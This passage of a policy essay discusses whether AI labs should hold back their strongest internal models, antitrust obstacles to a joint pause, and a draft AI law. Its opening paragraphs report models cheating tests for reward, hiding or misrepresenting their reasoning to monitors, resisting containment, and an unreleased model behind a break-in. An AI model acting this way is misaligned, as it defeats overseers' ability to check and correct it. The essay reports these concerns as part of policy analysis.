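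Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described these worries to Axios (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said the internal models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in some tests. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

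The sources describe two main technical problems. Developers reward models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes give a misleading version of it. More testing time will not fix either problem unless researchers also find better methods.

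OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had not been released. Employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would put profits first. This fear is a prediction and doesn't show that they have done so, and anonymous sources with strong views may not represent their colleagues.

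Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The companies could then sell the results of the models' work in science or business, and so earn money even from a model they considered too dangerous to release. This would also weaken the link between competition and release dates.

Slower releases can therefore widen the gap between what a developer has and what the public can use. If Anthropic keeps improving its internal models but launches each one six weeks later than it otherwise would, the public falls another six weeks behind. A training delay doesn't widen the gap, because it holds back the internal model too. The 14-day wait limits what the company can do with its internal lead, but only briefly.

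The gap between a developer's internal and released models also makes outside scrutiny harder. Customers and independent researchers can't find faults in a model they have never used, and competitors can't see how far ahead its developer is. Embedded evaluators could replace some of this scrutiny if they had access to the strongest models and could report what they found.

### Why the companies can't simply agree to wait

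If delaying alone would hurt a company too much or achieve too little, companies could all agree to wait. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Each company may decide on its own to sell less or launch later, but competitors generally may not agree to do so.

Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. An agreement among AI companies to delay releasing models would differ in many ways, but their lawyers would have to take that ruling seriously.

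On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Courts usually want evidence of an agreement beyond similar behaviour or opinions. The launches that critics had called hypocritical could help the companies by suggesting that there was no agreement to hold anything back.

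Anthropic's June position is legally more awkward than its November delay because a promise to pause if rivals pause can sound like an invitation to make a deal. The law makes it easiest for a company to delay its training alone, which requires nobody's consent but leaves the company most exposed to competition.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Constantin noted that they had nobody to ask for one in Europe. Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. He is probably right about sharing test methods or warning a rival about a newly discovered fault, since neither requires companies to restrict what they sell. Amodei's concern is stronger for agreements on how fast to train or when to launch.

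In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who gave their views opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect companies that used safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors. Guidance carries less of that danger, but it mainly covers what the government itself would challenge and would not necessarily stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did.

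### Limits that apply to everyone

Companies are much freer to jointly ask Congress for a law than to make a private agreement. A law could also remove the main disadvantage of delaying alone, because rivals would have to wait too.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would affect development inside the companies, which a rule about public releases might not change.

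The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could slow a careless company without setting a release date, because the company would have to count more of the harm when deciding whether to test for another week. Amodei supports liability where a company has failed to take reasonable care, but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety.

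People who want binding limits disagree about what to limit. Amodei is open to capping the compute that companies use for AI research, but he prefers to block training or deployment when safety measures haven't kept up with a model's capabilities. CyberScoop reports that he likes this approach because it gives companies an incentive to make their technology safer. Lifland prefers compute caps. A cap holds back both careful and careless companies, while Amodei's approach depends on somebody judging whether a model is safe enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over those judgements, though he still wants the government to have the power to block models.

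Timing is a serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about 20 more models by then. If a developer expected limits on growth to start on a known date, it would also have a reason to train its biggest model just before then. Amodei had described political institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

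Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the White House may resist new AI rules. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. If Amodei is right that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, American companies could stop together for at most about a year before losing their lead, unless China accepted similar limits or chip controls widened the gap.
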